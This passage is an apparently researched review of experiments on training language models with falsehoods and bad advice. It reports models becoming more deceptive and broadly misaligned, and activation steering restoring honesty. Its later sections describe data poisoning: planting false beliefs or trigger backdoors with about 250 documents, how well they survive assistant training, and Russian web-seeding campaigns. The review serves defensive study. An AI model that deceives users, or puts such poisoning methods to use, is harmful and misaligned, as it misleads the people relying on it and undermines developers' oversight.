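DeceptionBench gives weaker evidence that such small amounts of bad data affect honesty. Hu and colleagues report that training data with 2 per cent wrong answers made Qwen2.5 more deceptive, but the rate rose only from 18.9 to 22.8 per cent, or about seven questions out of 180. When they used a different set of ordinary data, the rate started at 25.2 per cent and ended between 19.2 and 25.4 per cent, whatever the share of wrong answers. The MASK results make it plausible that a few per cent of bad advice can affect honesty, but the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the model, the other data and the situation.

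### Steering a model back towards honesty

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a larger model. Training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its overall MASK score from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. This comparison is with the original model rather than a matched control, so something other than the falsity of the advice may have caused part of the fall.

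They then tried to reverse the change while the model was answering. They first put the original model in 50 situations where it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and told it either to admit the mistake or to deflect. A simple classifier found the direction v, of length 1, that best separated the activations for honest and dishonest replies. During later answers, their method checks each token's activation h and moves it only if it lies on the dishonest side of a boundary m:

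h_new = h + (s − h·v)v, if h·v < m

Here s is a target on the honest side. This raised the fine-tuned model's score to 79.4 per cent. A variant that moves activations further when they are deeper on the dishonest side raised the score to 74.6 per cent.

Both scores are far above the original model's 56.3 per cent, so steering did more than undo the bad training. The same methods raised the original model to 81.2 and 75.5 per cent, almost the same as the fine-tuned one, so steering evidently pushes either version towards honesty. The results also show that training on bad advice left the direction separating honest from dishonest answers largely intact. The model could still answer honestly but did so less often. Steering also lowered the original model's score on a general exam, from 82.2 to 65.8 per cent with the more effective method and to 78.9 with the variant.

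### Deception across models and training sets

The broadest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of training. Some behaviours were already common, so they expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

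Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If deception rises from 60 to 80 per cent of answers, Δ is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5.

Deception increased in every model, and for nine of the 13 datasets it changed more than any other behaviour. Control models, trained on good answers to the same prompts, showed almost no overall change. The questions usually used to test for emergent misalignment often failed to detect the deception. Training on one set of flawed mathematics produced no misaligned answers to those questions, yet the Δ for deception was 0.31.

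For Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion weights, Δ averaged 0.425 for deception but 0.001 for hallucination, and the model's abilities hardly changed. If training had simply made the model worse at recalling facts, hallucination should have risen too. But Domingues and colleagues judged deception against reference answers instead of the model's own beliefs, so this is still indirect evidence of dishonesty as defined here.

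The effect varied between models, and Qwen3.8, with 27 billion weights, barely changed on any measure (Δ = 0.005 for deception). It may be harder to alter this way because the adapters reached only some of the parts that pass information between tokens. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

### Was it the falsehood or the harm?

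Bad advice about medicine or money is both false and harmful. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran two content filters on bad medical and financial advice, and the filters flagged 76 to 99 per cent of it as harmful. If training on such advice makes a model dishonest, the model may have learned to say things it represents as false, or it may have learned to act against the user's interests. Training on sound advice can't separate these two causes, because sound advice is both true and harmless.

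Training on insecure code caused broad misalignment, even though a program with a security hole need not assert anything untrue. This suggests that falsity isn't necessary. The apparent purpose of the code mattered more. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure answers, but rewrote the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. That model did not become broadly misaligned on the usual questions. In the toy calculation, a good character would also give those answers, so they are weak evidence of which character wrote them. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained this way still gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the questions resembled the teaching requests.

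Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, also suggest that harmful intent causes misalignment. They trained two small models on wrong advice about health, careers and cars, or on answers to the same kinds of question written in an evil character. The evil answers caused strong misalignment, while the wrong ones caused almost none but lowered scores on a general exam. This seems to conflict with the OpenAI results, which came from a much larger model. The wrong advice may still have made the models dishonest, because the test counted only clear malice and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, became less honest on MASK when Hu and colleagues trained it on wrong medical answers.

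The mathematics results make it less likely that harmful content is the whole explanation. A wrong solution to a textbook problem endangers nobody, yet training on such solutions had similar effects to training on bad advice in several of these studies. In OpenAI's tests, wrong answers in mathematics caused about as much misalignment as wrong answers in the other advice subjects. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Llama scored 34.3 for honesty on supplied facts after training on flawed mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. These results don't show whether a model learned to assert what it disbelieves or only to give bad help, since a wrong solution can teach both.

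## Do harmless falsehoods make a model dishonest?

To find out whether falsity alone causes the damage, researchers have to train models on false statements that could hurt nobody. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) describes an early attempt, which trained GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on wrong answers to trivia questions. Across 150 prompts, which included provocative questions and requests for jokes, the average toxicity score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini. The paper suggests that models infer wrong norms from wrong facts. But these scores measure toxicity rather than dishonesty, and the paper compares each model with its original version, so fine-tuning itself may have caused part of the rise.

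Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, that a falsehood does wider harm if the model asserts it while still representing it as false. On their account, a falsehood that the model comes to believe should do little harm, however untrue it is. They call the mismatch between what a model asserts and what it represents "internal inconsistency", and they tested whether more of it leads to more misalignment.

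### Five grades of wrongness

The researchers took questions from four subjects: arithmetic word problems, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They instructed a model to give wrong answers, then had it rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. Before training, they deleted these instructions, leaving only ordinary questions with confident wrong answers. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five grades with 1,672 questions each. As a check, the larger GPT-4.1 rated 350 of the mathematics answers and put them in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90).

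One of the trivia questions asked where to see the Eiffel Tower. The answers included Madrid in the lowest grade, London in the middle grade, and floating in the Gulf of Mexico in the highest. Madrid and London are equally false, so the grades measure absurdity as well as falsity. In mathematics, the lowest grade contained mostly sound working with a careless slip, such as an answer of 110 instead of 108, while the highest contained working that made no sense.

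The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each grade, and another copy for each subject on correct answers. They then asked every copy two sets of unrelated questions, one from Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment and the other from the UK AI Security Institute. For mathematics, 4 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on the lowest grade and over 60 per cent after training on the highest.

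In all four subjects, models became more misaligned when trained on answers that the original model believed less. The correlations were stronger than 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions and stronger than 0.7 on the institute's. With only five grades per subject, a correlation of 0.8, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in ten. But four subjects are much less likely to agree by chance, and the researchers also reproduced the pattern in a small Qwen2.5 model and in Gemma 4.

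Loss of ability doesn't explain the result either. Training on some grades of trivia slightly lowered scores on a general exam, and training on some grades of cooking made the model a little worse at following instructions, but neither loss grew with wrongness. The small Qwen2.5 model also stopped refusing requests after training on even the mildest grade, and this change was unrelated to wrongness too.

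The 60 per cent figure may not carry over to other settings. Domingues and colleagues trained models on flawed mathematics and found no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions. Their flawed mathematics was probably less absurd than the highest grade here. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was also one fifth as high, and they did not test Qwen3.6-27B.

### What the model writes, picks and represents

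Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared three measures of what the trained models believed, using questions left out of training. The six options in their multiple-choice test were the right answer and one wrong answer from each grade. They rotated the letters so that a preference for "A" could not affect the result. For the truthfulness probe, they reported the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one, which is 0.5 if the probe can't tell them apart.

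| Measure | Original model | After training on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers | Ordinary replies | About as wrong as the training answers |
| Multiple-choice probabilities | Favour the truth, more clearly when the alternative is more wrong | Still favour the truth |
| Truthfulness probe | Separates very wrong answers from the truth more easily than mildly wrong ones | Separates the trained kind of answer from the truth less well as wrongness increases |

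By the multiple-choice measure, the model is dishonest about the subject it was trained on, because it writes one answer while giving a higher probability to another. But if the probe measures belief, the most misaligned models had gone furthest towards accepting the kind of falsehood they were trained on, so their answers would be sincere errors.

Another explanation for the mismatch is that the training only taught the models how to reply to open questions. It included no multiple-choice questions, so their old preferences could survive in that format, much as Tian and Rizoiu's models preferred one capital when asked directly and another in the guessing game. The models' answers would still conflict, but the difference in question format would explain this without any general willingness to say false things.

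To look for changes in character, the researchers also asked each trained model 50 neutral questions and measured how far its activations had moved along persona vectors for eight traits. The largest shifts were towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and all three grew as the training answers became more wrong. This is the most direct sign of dishonesty in the experiment, but it doesn't show that the models told more lies.

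### One false fact at a time

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also tried changing a single fact, because developers do update facts in trained models but would never deliberately teach one that the Eiffel Tower floats. Of 20 candidate facts, they kept the 12 whose true version the original model already believed, according to the probe. The other eight were all events from after the model's training data ended. The false claims included that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union in 2016 and that the German parliament had rejected a law legalising cannabis. Others concerned Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean.

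For each fact, they wrote 120 questions that didn't assume either version. One of the questions about Brexit was whether a phone plan with EU roaming works on a trip from London to Paris. A model then answered them under three different instructions:

- For the true version, the instruction described what really happened and told the model that it knew this with complete confidence.
- For the *instructed-false* version, the model had to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, always on the basis of one false claim, and never admit that the claim was false.
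- For the *immersive-false* version, the instruction described a world in which the false claim was true, including what followed from it, and told the model that it knew the claim to be true.

As before, the researchers deleted the instructions, including any order to lie or description of an alternative world. They trained the model only on the questions and answers, and the two false versions asserted the same thing.

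After training, the researchers measured surviving belief, which is how far the true fact still outranks the false one:

surviving belief = (average probe score of true statements − average score of false ones) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts, and dividing by it puts all the facts on one scale. Suppose s is 0.5 and the true statements about Brexit average 1.5. If the false ones average 0.5, surviving belief is 2, and the model still represents the true result. If training has raised the false ones to 2.0, surviving belief is −1, and the model now represents the false result instead.

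Every model trained on an instructed-false set asserted the false fact when asked new questions about it. Models that retained more belief in the true fact were more misaligned on unrelated subjects. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on the institute's. Models trained on the true versions gave concerning answers no more often than the original model.

These correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few facts. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.85 to 0.99 for the first and 0.35 to 0.93 for the second. The 0.96 also seems to leave out the false claim about Pluto, which caused more misalignment than would be expected from how much of the belief survived.

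The results also conflict with those of the graded experiment, where the probe detected less remaining distinction between truth and falsehood in the more misaligned models. Here, it detected more. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say that the two patterns match, but the patterns match only if one uses multiple-choice probabilities for the graded answers and the probe for the single facts. Under a clear account of disbelief, the same measure should give the same pattern in both experiments.

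The researchers also checked the Brexit and cannabis-law models for other changes. Scores on the general exam stayed within about a point of the original model's. The instructed-false models scored 5 to 8 points lower than the true controls on following instructions. Their willingness to help with harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. It was higher than the control's for Brexit (0.042 compared with 0.020) and lower for the cannabis law (0.018 compared with 0.038).

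### An order to lie or a story to believe

The comparison between the two false versions is the most informative part of the study, because it keeps the fact the same. On Betley and colleagues' questions, the immersive-false model was less misaligned for all 12 facts. On the institute's questions, it was less misaligned for 11 of 12, and the two versions were level for the claim about mitochondria. If the framing made no difference and each fact were a coin toss, the immersive version would do better on at least 11 of 12 facts only about three times in a thousand:

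(12 + 1) / 2¹² ≈ 0.003

The difference was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and it almost disappeared for three other facts, including the writer Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. This fits the hypothesis reasonably well. The oceans appear in far more of a model's training texts than Fosse's prize does, so a bare assertion may be enough to change what the model believes about the prize but not about the oceans.

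Most of the immersive-false models had a surviving belief below zero, so they had come to represent the false version as true. But belief can't explain the whole difference in misalignment, because the immersive-false models were still less misaligned than the instructed-false ones at the same level of surviving belief. Either the probe misses part of what the model believes, or the two sets of answers differ in some other way that affects behaviour.

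### Screening the training data

If answers written under an order to lie are worse for a model, a developer would want to find them before training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran two content filters on the false answers for seven of the facts. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged at most 2.25 per cent of any set, and GPT-4o, used as a judge of harm, flagged at most 1.25 per cent. Both flagged most of the bad medical and financial advice. But Llama Guard seems to have reacted partly to the topic, because it also flagged 48.8 per cent of a set of prudent financial advice.

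A simple classifier that counted words could tell the two false versions apart with 89.3 per cent accuracy. When the researchers trained it on six facts and tested it on the seventh, its accuracy fell to 59.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It had mostly learned wording specific to each fact, which wouldn't help a developer with a new dataset.

They also ran the answers through the original model and measured their positions along the eight persona vectors. Both false versions scored higher than their true controls on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so this method does detect falsehood. But the two false versions scored similarly on average, and the paper concludes that persona vectors can't be used to distinguish them.

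That conclusion is a little too strong. The instructed-false answers scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. On dishonesty, the scores differed clearly for four facts. The researchers suspect that the sycophancy score reflects the instruction, since a model that has to assert a claim without qualification is already being compliant. The score might therefore fail on data written differently. A developer would also have had to know in advance which of the eight traits to check.

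Persona vectors ranked the graded answers fairly well within a subject. In the small Qwen model, the median rank correlation between wrongness and the dishonesty score was 0.80. But the scores started from such different levels in different subjects that no single cut-off would have worked for all subjects. When the researchers pooled the subjects, the correlation between the dishonesty score and measured misalignment was only 0.05.

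### False guesses about who wrote a blog

Two researchers writing on LessWrong in 2026 also trained models on harmless falsehoods, but found that it made almost no difference whether the training answers were true or false. They asked Qwen2.5 32B to read 400 blog posts, work out each author's gender from the writing, explain its reasoning and commit to one answer. It was right about 284 authors and wrong about 116.

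They used these answers to make two comparisons. In the first, they trained one copy of the model on the right answers and another on the wrong ones. In the second, they trained two copies on the 284 right answers, but for one copy they changed the final line to the opposite gender and left the reasoning alone. An altered answer might include reasoning that the tone slightly suggested a woman, followed by the conclusion that the author was a man.

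To see whether dishonesty spread, they asked 90 questions about subjects the Chinese government censors. A Claude model scored how far each reply adopted the Communist Party's framing, how much it dodged the question, and how well it covered and acknowledged the documented record. The researchers also used MASK and tests of false premises, popular misconceptions, social bias, sycophancy and behaviour as an agent.

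All four copies adopted the party's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model. But the change was the same in copies trained on false answers as in those trained on true ones, for both framing and dodging. Without the copies trained on true answers as controls, one might have concluded that training on falsehoods makes a model more honest. The result was similar in Gemma 3 27B, and it held when the researchers replaced ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning or with a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

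The model may not have known that its wrong guesses were wrong, in which case it learned errors and not lies. The researchers therefore looked for false answers that contradicted something the model knew. They sampled 16 answers for each post and kept the 34 false ones that a judge rated as persuasive, ignoring whether the conclusion was right. A probe that read the model's activations just before the model began to reason identified the author's real gender in 74 per cent of these cases.

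Training on this selection had a stronger but still weak effect. On the questions about censored subjects, this version was the most dishonest and the only one to adopt the party's framing more often. Its results on MASK did not change, and the researchers did not run all of their other tests on it. They also tried telling the model during training to play someone who knew the truth and wanted to mislead, but this had no consistent effect either.

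The evidence that the model knew the truth is also weak. The probe was correct in 25 of 34 cases, or 74 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 57 to 85 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers had trained the probe on the authors' real genders, so it may just have learned to find clues in the text. A model's activations can carry information about word choice and topic without the model concluding that the author is a woman.

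### Why the results differ

| | Graded wrong answers | Single false facts | Guesses about authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen2.5 32B |
| Size of each false training set | 1,672 questions | Answers to 120 questions | 34 to 284 answers |
| Evidence that the model knew better | It gave the wrong answer a low probability | A probe favoured the true fact before training | It was right about 71% of authors, and a probe was right about 74% in the smallest set |
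| Main tests | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Censored subjects, MASK and others |
| Effect of false answers compared with true ones | Large at the highest grades | Larger when belief in the true fact survived | Almost none |

The most plausible reason for the difference is how strongly the models disbelieved what they were trained to say. Nobody can be sure of a blogger's gender from a few paragraphs, and an honest model gets it wrong 29 per cent of the time. A model that always reported the opposite of its honest guess would be wrong 71 per cent of the time. In the toy calculation about good and bad characters, a wrong answer therefore raises the odds of a bad character by much less than a wrong trivia answer does:

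wrong guess about an author: 0.71 / 0.29 ≈ 2.4

wrong trivia answer: 0.5 / 0.01 = 50

The calculation explains why the effect should be weaker, but not why it was close to zero. Taken literally, it implies that even a factor of 2.4 would add up over a hundred answers.

A falsehood doesn't seem to change the model just because it is obvious. The answers with altered endings openly contradicted their own reasoning, yet training on them changed the model no more than training on the unaltered ones did. An obvious contradiction within the text may matter less than contradicting something the model is sure of, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

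The small amount of data is a good reason to discount the result from the 34 persuasive answers. It explains the main result less well, because that result came from up to 284 answers, while the single-fact experiments used only 120 questions each. The training on authors' genders also clearly changed the model, as the fall in party framing shows, but the change didn't differ when the answers were false.

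Finally, the two teams measured different things. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues counted misaligned answers, including violent or power-seeking ones, while the LessWrong researchers mostly looked at honesty. Misalignment and dishonesty are only loosely connected. In a comparison of 104 fine-tuned models, Domingues and colleagues found that the score on Betley and colleagues' eight questions explained 79 per cent of the variation in anti-human sentiment but only 28 per cent of the variation in deception. A model could therefore give many misaligned answers without becoming much more deceptive.

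This also means that the larger study can't by itself show whether harmless falsehoods make a model dishonest on other subjects. Better evidence comes from two other studies, one by Hu and colleagues and one by Domingues and colleagues. Both found more dishonesty on questions from MASK after training on flawed mathematics, which suggests that training on harmless falsehoods can make a model less honest elsewhere. But deception is hard to score. On a small sample, the two models that graded answers for Domingues and colleagues agreed only moderately with a human about which ones were deceptive (0.44 and 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

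None of these tests shows that a model has begun to plan deceptions. Smith and Chughtai (2025) use "strategic deception" only for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, not for saying known falsehoods without deceptive intent. Training on wrong trivia answers teaches a model only to say known falsehoods. The LessWrong researchers suspect that a general disposition to deceive would require more, such as an agent that repeatedly succeeds in concealing private information.

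### Is disbelief the cause?

Even if absurd answers cause misalignment, the model's disbelief in them may not be the reason. In the graded experiment, the answers that the model disbelieved most were also the strangest. A person who says that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico is probably joking or lying, while someone who says it is in Madrid may be confused. If the model lowered its loss by taking on the character of a joker or a liar, the results would be the same, even if a conflict between its words and its beliefs played no part.

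A model also assigns lower probability to answers that are more wrong, and training on less likely answers changes its weights more. Dubiński and colleagues found some evidence that this affects misalignment. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B on several sets of confident wrong answers to trivia questions, which differed in how likely the model rated the answers. The less likely answers caused more misalignment when the prompt resembled the training.

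Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This seems to contradict the hypothesis, since a model should disbelieve an obvious error more. However, the difference may come from their scoring, and most of the advice they used was harmful as well as false. Their result is a reason to doubt that more obvious errors always cause more misalignment, but it doesn't refute a link between misalignment and disbelief.

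The comparison of instructed and immersive answers avoids some of these problems, because the false claim is the same in both. But a model told to be wrong wrote one set and a model playing along with a story wrote the other, and the answers may carry traces of that difference. Domingues and colleagues cite *Subliminal Learning* (2025), in which Cloud and colleagues report that models pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in training data. The student model could have picked up some of the stance of the model that wrote the answers, whatever the student believed about Brexit. One way to check would be to have people or an unrelated model rewrite both sets in the same style.

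Training a model on answers it disbelieves also seems to do less harm if the training prompt gives it a reason for answering falsely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of its own wrong answers to trivia questions and kept the instruction that had asked for wrong answers in the training prompts. The model presumably disbelieved the answers as much as it would have without the instruction. Yet it gave no misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the prompt contained a harmless variant of the instruction, or one that asked for right answers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B, in which 3 of 721 answers were misaligned under a harmless variant.

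However, 11.6 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned when the prompt contained the exact training instruction. The instruction was to give wrong answers only to trivia and truthful, helpful replies to everything else, and the original model gave almost no misaligned answers under it. So training on harmless falsehoods can cause misalignment even when the model is openly told to produce them, and the instruction mainly changes when the misalignment appears.

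The training method may also matter. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only low-rank adapters. The FAR.AI article *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* suggests that such adapters have little capacity to learn a new, narrow skill, so they amplify a character already in the model. If that is right, full fine-tuning might teach a model to be wrong about trivia without changing the rest of its behaviour. Wang and colleagues did get broad misalignment from reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers, so the effect doesn't depend on copying wrong text. But they rewarded insecure code and bad advice about health, law and cars, which again combines falsehood with harm. Synthetic document finetuning would be another useful test, because it often leaves a model only partly believing an egregious claim.

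A more decisive experiment would keep the training answers the same and vary what the model believes beforehand. Researchers could first use synthetic documents to convince one copy of a model that Britain voted to remain, then give that copy and the original the same answers to train on. If disbelief causes the harm, the results should look like this:

| Training answers | Original model, which knows that Leave won | Copy that believes Remain won |
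|---|---|---|
| "Remain won" | Becomes misaligned | Stays aligned |
| "Leave won" | Stays aligned | Becomes misaligned, although the answers are true |

If falsity or a liar's tone causes the misalignment, both models should become misaligned after training on "Remain won" and neither should after training on "Leave won". Neither team ran this experiment. It would not rule out surprise as the cause, because each model would also assign lower probability to the answers it disbelieves. To test surprise separately, researchers would need to train a model on true but unexpected statements about events after its training data ended, on which it has no firm beliefs. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues screened out such facts. If training on them also made a model misaligned, surprise would be a better explanation than disbelief.

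## What does this mean for data poisoning?

In most experiments so far, researchers trained models on concentrated sets of false text that they controlled. An attacker usually has much less control. An outsider can put false documents on the public web and hope that a developer collects them, but those documents will make up only a tiny part of the training data. The danger depends on how much false text it takes to change a model, and on whether the change lasts through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

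### Planted beliefs and hidden triggers

Data poisoning can plant a false belief in a model, for example that a vaccine is dangerous, which then affects the model's answers to anyone who asks about the vaccine. It can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger such as an unusual string of characters. Much of the best-known evidence on poisoning concerns triggers and may not apply to false beliefs, because the training data also contains true statements that contradict them.

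Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a model's chance of giving a false answer equals the false share of the texts on that subject:

P(false) = f / (f + t)

where f is the number of false documents and t the number of true ones. Nobody else writes about a string that the attacker invented, so t is zero, and 250 documents are the model's only guide to what follows it. If the training data also contain 1,000 true documents about a vaccine, 250 false ones give a probability of 0.2. If the developer then collects 20 times as much data, t rises to 20,000 and the probability falls to about 0.01. More data dilutes the false belief but leaves the trigger alone. Real models don't follow this formula closely (most of Churina and colleagues' models favoured the false answer when only half the texts were false), but it gives a reason not to assume that the two attacks need the same amount of text.

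False text can also influence an answer without training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and add the pages they find to the prompt. In November 2020, as Tian and Rizoiu recount, Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading websites. Influencing answers this way takes very little text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an attack on document retrieval that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with five planted documents per question. The influence is also easier to undo, because a developer can block the site, whereas changing a belief in the weights takes further training.

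### How much false text is enough?

The largest experiment on triggers suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more clean text. They planted a trigger meant to make a model write gibberish. The trigger failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

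All of these results concern triggers, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether other behaviours need more data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation of propaganda in training data by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, nevertheless cites 250 documents as the number needed to compromise a model's answers in general.

Medical misinformation tests beliefs more directly. In *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated attack on the Pile, a public collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, replacing as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm. In one case described in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 2,000 false articles supplied 1 million of 100 billion tokens, and the model produced 4.8 per cent more harmful content, a modest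 increase from a very small share of the data. This figure measures what the model wrote, so it doesn't show how firmly the model held any particular false claim.

A third experiment makes it possible to check whether number or share matters for something closer to a belief. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. No trigger was involved. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the statement favouring the chosen company, compared with a clean model of the same size. They report doses as shares, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the number of poisoned tokens is easy to work out:

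poisoned tokens ≈ 40 × weights × share

| Weights | Share poisoned | Poisoned tokens, roughly | Shift in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2,600,000 | +18.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5,200,000 | +18.7 |

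Sorted this way, the shifts rise steadily with the number of poisoned tokens. The clearest evidence is in the second and third rows, where the shares differ tenfold but the effects are nearly the same. So Souly and colleagues' finding may extend to some planted opinions, at least before assistant training. However, larger models learn more from each example, which could hide some dilution. The web also contains few documents that compare Citroën with Renault, so t in the formula is small. The result could be quite different for a claim that thousands of reliable pages contradict.

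### Does assistant training remove it?

Developers usually choose the data for assistant training more carefully than web text, and that training might undo the effects of poisoned web text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models with 604 million to 7 billion weights. The team poisoned 0.1 per cent of 100 billion pretraining tokens. One set of poisoned texts contained 50 false factual comparisons, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, and 50 comparisons that favoured one product over another. The team then trained the models on helpful answers, followed by pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

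The finished assistants still leaned towards the planted answers on both kinds of comparison. In one sample, the largest model told a user that Texas is slightly smaller than California. But the paper's much lower figure, 0.001 per cent, applies only to a trigger that makes models produce gibberish. A trigger meant to make them comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive.

If the false text was spread evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens, the same amount Alber and colleagues used on vaccines. Implanting a plausible claim by synthetic document finetuning took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The measures differ too much for these figures to establish a threshold, but the current evidence suggests that planting a single belief takes thousands of documents rather than hundreds.

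Graf and colleagues found that the effect persisted much less than Zhang and colleagues did. After they fine-tuned their models on clean conversations, the smallest kept 7.4 of the 18.6 points it had gained at the highest dose, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. Too small a dose can't explain the difference, because at the highest dose the largest model had read about 52 million tokens about a single pair of companies. The two teams used different conversations for the later training, which may be the reason, but neither tested whether varying them changed the result.

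The trend with size is also reversed for triggers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor planted in pretraining survived clean assistant training more strongly in larger models. The largest model in either study had only 4 billion weights, so we can't safely extend either trend to the models people actually use.

Graf and colleagues' result is also less reassuring because of how they tested the models. They compared the probabilities of two statements, and a model can pass such a test while the falsehood still affects its decisions, as Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game showed. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, training on the true facts made the models answer direct questions correctly again, but they chose no better than chance in the game. That training used true statements about the same capitals, so clean conversations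 may not have the same effect.

### Attempts to seed the web

The best-documented attempt is a Moscow-based group of websites called Pravda, after the Russian word for truth. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that its roughly 150 sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and similar sources. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, believes the network is meant to influence chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which fits that view.

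NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories, and they repeated them about a third of the time. Several of the chatbots search the web, so they may have found the stories when NewsGuard asked. The test therefore can't show that the articles are in the chatbots' training data, though the Alliance for Securing Democracy takes it as evidence that they are. Lawfare describes how a false story can fill the search results in a data void, a subject that few reliable sources cover. A data void would also help an attacker in training, because it keeps t small. To separate the two routes, one would have to ask the same questions with search turned off, about stories published before the model's training data ends.

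DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on, and found 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. These are still a very small share of the archive, which holds about 2 billion pages in each monthly release. The network's stories include at least 207 provably false claims. Even if every archived article repeated one of them, each claim would appear in fewer than 200 articles on average, well below the thousands that the experiments needed. Copies in other languages and on other sites would raise that number, and a developer's filters would lower it.

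An article's presence in the Common Crawl archive doesn't mean that a model has learned it. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model without assistant training, the opening sentences of known articles to see whether it would continue them. The model's training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so it couldn't be used to test the Pravda network itself. It did continue, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT that promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model couldn't reproduce anything from another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. It also couldn't reproduce text from some Chinese sites, because the archive's crawler doesn't run the code that loads the text on their pages.

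The RT result is good evidence that the text, or a copy of it, was in the training data, but poor evidence that the model believes the story. A model that represents the story as false could still predict how the article continues, just as a person can recite a lie from memory. DFRLab's claim that only full retraining can remove harmful content from the weights is also too strong, because clean fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models.

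People have tried to get propaganda into training data, and some has ended up in at least one model. But no one has yet shown that such a campaign changed what a deployed model believes.

### What defenders can check

The cheapest place to stop a falsehood is before training. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that outsiders add to other people's web pages, such as comments, would reach a training set. They multiplied the share of pages that carry such text, the share of it that survives extraction from the page, and the share that passes a standard set of filters:

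0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

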